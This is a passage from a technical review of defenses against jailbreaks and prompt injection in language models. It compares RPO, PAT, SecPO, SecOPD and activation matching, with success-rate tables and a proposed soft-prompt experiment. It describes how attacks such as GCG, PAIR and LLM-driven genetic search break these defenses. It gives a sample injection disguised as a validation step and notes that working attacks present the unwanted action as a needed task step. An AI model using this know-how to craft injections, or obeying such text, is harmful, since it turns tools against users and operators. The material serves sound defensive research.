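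Mo and colleagues introduced PAT (Prompt Adversarial Tuning) the same year. It puts its tokens in front of the user's message and, according to Obidov and colleagues, trains them on harmless prompts as well as attacks to preserve utility. Zhou and colleagues object that PAT trains against only one attack, GCG, and so may transfer poorly to others.

The table gives RPO's reported attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, without and with the suffix. The first three columns come from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The last column is the average over six attacks on HarmBench, four of which RPO was not trained on.

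| Model | GCG | PAIR | Role-play prompt | HarmBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58 → 0 | 82 → 16 | 79 → 70 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 → 0 | 76 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

The role-play prompt was one of the three training attacks, yet it still worked on Vicuna 70 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Vicuna's weak safety training is the cause. Another likely reason is that Llama 2, the model they trained the suffix on, already refused this prompt every time, so training against it did little to improve the suffix. The results for PAIR, another training attack, are harder to explain. On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's ASR from 50 to 6 percent on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8 to 31.2 percent on HarmBench.

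They also let the attacker optimize with the finished suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16 to 20 percent and GCG's from 0 to 1 percent. On Llama 2, both stayed at zero, but GCG had broken the undefended model in only 2 percent of cases, so that result is very weak evidence for the defense. Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO almost every time. Obidov and colleagues found that fixed prompt defenses such as RPO and PAT underperform on models with weak safety training.

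RPO's training used few requests and few attacks and gave the attacker few turns, so its failure is poor evidence against the minimax objective. But RPO failed even though its suffix comes after the attacker's text, an advantage that a soft prompt at the front of the input lacks.

### What RPO's theorem assumes

Zhou and colleagues write that optimizing their objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". The guarantee is a lower bound on D, the improvement that the defense brings on a scale where a fully acceptable answer scores 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

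D(new attacker) ≥ D(training attacker) − √(log(1/δ) / 2n) + n·p,

where n is the number of training requests and p is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the training attacker on a given request.

The sign of the last term makes the guaranteed improvement larger when the new attacker is stronger, which contradicts the text beside the theorem that says the defense may then get worse. This happens because D for a new attacker is defined as the defended model's score under the *old* attacker minus the undefended model's score under the new one. Suppose the undefended model scores 0.9 under the training attack and 0.2 under a new one, and the defense raises the first score to 0.95. Then D is 0.05 for the training attacker and 0.75 for the new attacker, although nobody has tested the defended model against the new attack.

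The theorem also assumes that the minimax problem is solved exactly for each request separately, whereas RPO searches approximately for one suffix to use on all requests. With 25 requests and 95 percent confidence, the square-root term lowers the bound by 0.24. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker outside the training set, though these limits don't make RPO itself a worse defense.

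### Cheaper attacks in embedding space

The inner search takes a lot of computation for text. With the settings that Zhou and colleagues used, GCG runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 swaps in each, or about 256,000 candidate texts for a single request. Adversarial training needs new attacks as the defense changes. *SecPO*, an October 2026 paper on adversarial fine-tuning, puts the fastest gradient attacks on text at about one processor-minute per example. At that rate, attacking its 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 processor-hours.

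An attack on embeddings avoids the swaps. The trainer inserts a few free vectors into the input and moves them along the gradient for five or ten steps, each needing only one forward and one backward pass. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced this kind of training against jailbreaks in 2024. In principle it's also stricter, since free vectors can do anything a text of the same length can.

*SecPO* tried the method against prompt injection on Llama 3.1 8B and abandoned it. For each example, the attacker started with the embeddings of ten common words, such as "the" and "and", and adjusted these vectors to make the model obey the injection. The trainer then updated the model's weights. The paper tested six versions, combining three positions for the vectors with two attack lengths. Injections written in advance succeeded against these versions 2.2 to 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8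 percent after ordinary training on fixed text. In the worst case, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46.5 percent for the undefended model to 25.9 percent.

This is weaker evidence against embedding attacks than it looks, because those ASRs were measured on fixed injections, while adversarial training is meant to resist optimized ones. The inner attack may also have been too weak. At its learning rate, ten steps can move each number in a vector by roughly 0.005, while the numbers in a Llama 3.1 embedding average about 0.008 in size. The attack vectors therefore stayed fairly close to the embeddings of "the" and "and". Letting them move further might help, but it could also train the model against vectors that no text can produce and reduce utility further.

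### SecPO: the best of 240 injections

For its main defense, *SecPO* returned to text attacks and used a language model to search for them. The defense trains the model's weights rather than a soft prompt, and it changes both the loss and the training attacks used in Meta-SecAlign.

Each training example has a clean input x, an attacked version x′, the good answer y⁺ that the undefended model gives to x, and a bad answer y⁻ that obeys the injection. Write

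G(z) = log p(y⁺ | z) − log p(y⁻ | z)

for how strongly the model in training prefers the good answer on input z, and G₀ for the same quantity in the undefended model. The SecAlign loss is

−log σ(β[G(x′) − G₀(x′)]),

where σ is again the logistic function and β is 0.1. It rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the undefended model does under attack. That is a low bar, because the undefended model often falls for the attack. SecPO feeds the undefended model the clean input instead:

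−log σ(β[G(x′) − G₀(x)]).

Suppose an injection fools the undefended model completely, so that G₀(x′) is −40, while G₀(x) is 60. Halfway through training, the model is equally likely to give either answer, so G(x′) is 0. The strength of the next update is proportional to σ(−β[…]), which is 0.018 for the SecAlign loss and 0.998 for the SecPO loss. The SecAlign loss therefore barely updates a model that would still obey the injection half the time. In a comparison on the same data, the SecAlign loss lowered the log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, and the SecPO loss lowered it to about −700.

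The attacks come from a search against the model's current state. For every example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite writes eight candidate injections, the model in training answers them, and a second Gemini model scores from 1 to 10 how far each answer obeyed. Flash Lite then revises its injections. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection goes into the training set. In one example, the injected instruction is hidden in a note about a final validation step that supposedly requires an anagram of the word "fire". Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 data-center processors, or 288 processor-hours. That is about the same as the estimate for gradient attacks, but it excludes the two Gemini models, which ran elsewhere and cost extra.

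SecPO's developers then reused the finished injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. The table shows the effects of the searched injections and the loss separately. It gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent on 1,024 cases with varied planted tasks. The genetic and tree searches had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, had ten.

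| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | Searched injections, SecAlign loss | Searched injections, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tree search | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, tree search | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

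On Llama, most of the improvement came from better training attacks. On Qwen, where the injections were reused, the new loss contributed more to the defense against the two search attacks. Average utility over six benchmarks barely changed on either model.

On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, the genetic search broke SecPO's Qwen model in 8.8 percent of tasks within 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8 percent for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3 percent without a defense. The test had only 80 tasks, so 8.8 percent is seven successes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 17.2 percent. A successful attack cost $34.90 on average against SecPO and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. For every version, the tests also repeated the user's request to the model, which is itself a mild defense.

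The genetic and tree searches resemble the search used in training, because in all three a language model rewrites injections and a judge scores them. GCG better tests whether the defense generalizes, and it succeeded against SecPO's Llama model 5.8 percent of the time. It succeeded 24.6 percent of the time against DefensiveToken on the same base model, though in a different test. The attacks that still work tend to present the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task.

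### SecOPD under a second attacker

SecOPD, the fine-tuning defense from Peng and colleagues that scores each token of an answer, does not search for attacks during training. Most of its training injections are plain commands at the start or end of the data. It still held PISmith to a 9.0 percent success rate, which suggests that a good training signal could make up for weak training attacks.

That now looks too hopeful, because one adaptive attack, even a strong one, was not enough to test SecOPD. When *SecPO* ran the genetic search against SecOPD, the attack succeeded in 86.7 percent of cases. The two attacks differ in the number of attempts, 800 against ten, but SecPO's own models withstood both. Several people worked on both defenses, so the result is unlikely to reflect rivalry between teams. Retraining SecOPD on SecPO's injections, with everything else the same, lowered the genetic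 search's success rate to 34.4 percent and PISmith's to 0.4 percent.

### Matching hidden states

Activation consistency training gives up on answers as the training signal. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, feed the undefended model a clean prompt and the model in training an attacked version, then minimize

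Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²,

summed over all layers and the last few token positions. These are usually about six formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply and are the same in both prompts. If the hidden states there match, the model should start its reply as if the attack weren't present. The method needs no example answers, which saves a lot of computation on models that write out long reasoning first.

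Shah and colleagues compared matching hidden states with training on the clean prompt's answers, using the same prompts on five reasoning models. On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4 percent of the time against the answer-trained version and 29.6 percent against the hidden-state version. The order reversed against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on each defended model, which succeeded 57.4 percent of the time against the answer-trained version and 37.0 percent against the hidden-state version. Neither version held up on the small Gemma 4 model. The defense worked better against jailbreaks, where the trained attacker's success rate against matched hidden states fell to nearly zero on three of the five models. The study did not test attackers who can use gradients, and the injection attacker had only one instruction to plant, the familiar "Hacked!".

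### Could a few vectors learn as much?

All three of these defenses change weights. A prefix can't alter how one piece of text attends to another in the first layer, so it might not be able to learn what they learned. The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared the StruQ and SecAlign losses on Llama 3.1 and also tested twenty vectors and a small add-on to the weights. The table gives win rates on ordinary requests. Without a defense, the win rate is 29.1%.

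| Trained part | StruQ loss | SecAlign loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 28.4 | 18.7 |
| 5 vectors | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| 20 vectors | 29.0 | 19.6 |
| Small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | 27.6 | 27.5 |

With the SecAlign loss, the ASR on fixed injections was zero in every row. The lower win rates seem to come at least partly from the optimization, which depended heavily on the learning rate in Chen and colleagues' other experiments. They attributed the lower win rates to the small number of vectors, but the full table doesn't quite support that. Twenty vectors did much worse than five, even though a set of twenty could contain the five good ones plus filler. The five-vector win rate is also only 0.6 points below LoRA's, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 805 test requests.

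Some evidence suggests that a model needs to change very little to refuse jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states of the trained and untrained models, which gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the later layers of the untrained Qwen3-8B during use made it refuse jailbreaks, nearly all of them at the highest strength. False refusals stayed near zero at half that strength but reached about 21 percent at the highest. Much of what the model learned in training thus amounts to adding a constant, which is close to what a prefix does in an attention head.

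Two findings limit what this result shows. Subtracting the same directions from the trained model made it comply again, so an attacker could search for text that has a similar effect. Obidov's fixed vector, which had to produce a useful direction from inside the sequence, also made three of five models more vulnerable. Defending against prompt injection is even harder, because the right response is different for every request and no single direction can produce them all.

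Training the vision transformer's prompts on attacks computed with those prompts in place helped a great deal, but less than training all the weights. Other soft prompts may follow the same pattern.

### An experiment with existing parts

None of the soft-prompt defenses for language models described so far used this kind of training. *SecPO* mentions a related method, AEGIS (2025), which optimizes written defensive prompts against simulated adaptive injections. Testing the same approach on soft prompts would require few new components.

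SecPO's loss suits a soft prompt well. It compares the defended model on the attacked input with the undefended model on the clean one, and with a frozen model the second is simply the same model without t. No extra copy is necessary. Llama 3.1 8B is the natural choice, since both DefensiveToken and SecPO have results for it. The test could go in stages:

1. **Train on SecPO's published injections.** Train five vectors, twenty vectors and a LoRA add-on on the same data with the same loss, and tune the learning rate separately for each. This needs no attack search, so a run should take no longer than DefensiveToken's original training, which used more than twice as many examples.
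2. **Search against the current vectors.** Repeat the training with a new search for the best of 240 injections as t changes. The published injections target a model whose weights were changing, and the weak spots of a soft prompt may lie elsewhere.
3. **Add an attacker with free vectors.** Alternate gradient steps on t and on the attacker's vectors, with a limit on the size of the attacker's. Without a limit, one huge vector could drown out the defense, and training would only damage utility.
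4. **Attack the results with methods absent from training.** These should include GCG with t in place, PISmith and the genetic search. SecPO's published version of that search can attack 80 AgentDojo tasks up to 800 times each for less than $200.

Utility tests should include text to translate or summarize that happens to contain instructions, a weak point of DefensiveToken.

The LoRA add-on is the control. If it resists the new attacks but the vectors fail even against the injections they were trained on, then either the vectors lack capacity or the optimizer can't find good ones, and the next thing to try would be more vectors or vectors in every layer. If the vectors resist the training injections but not the new attacks, they have learned to recognize one attacker's style. If five vectors do nearly as well as the add-on against all the attacks, DefensiveToken's weakness against GCG came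 mostly from what Chen and colleagues trained it on.
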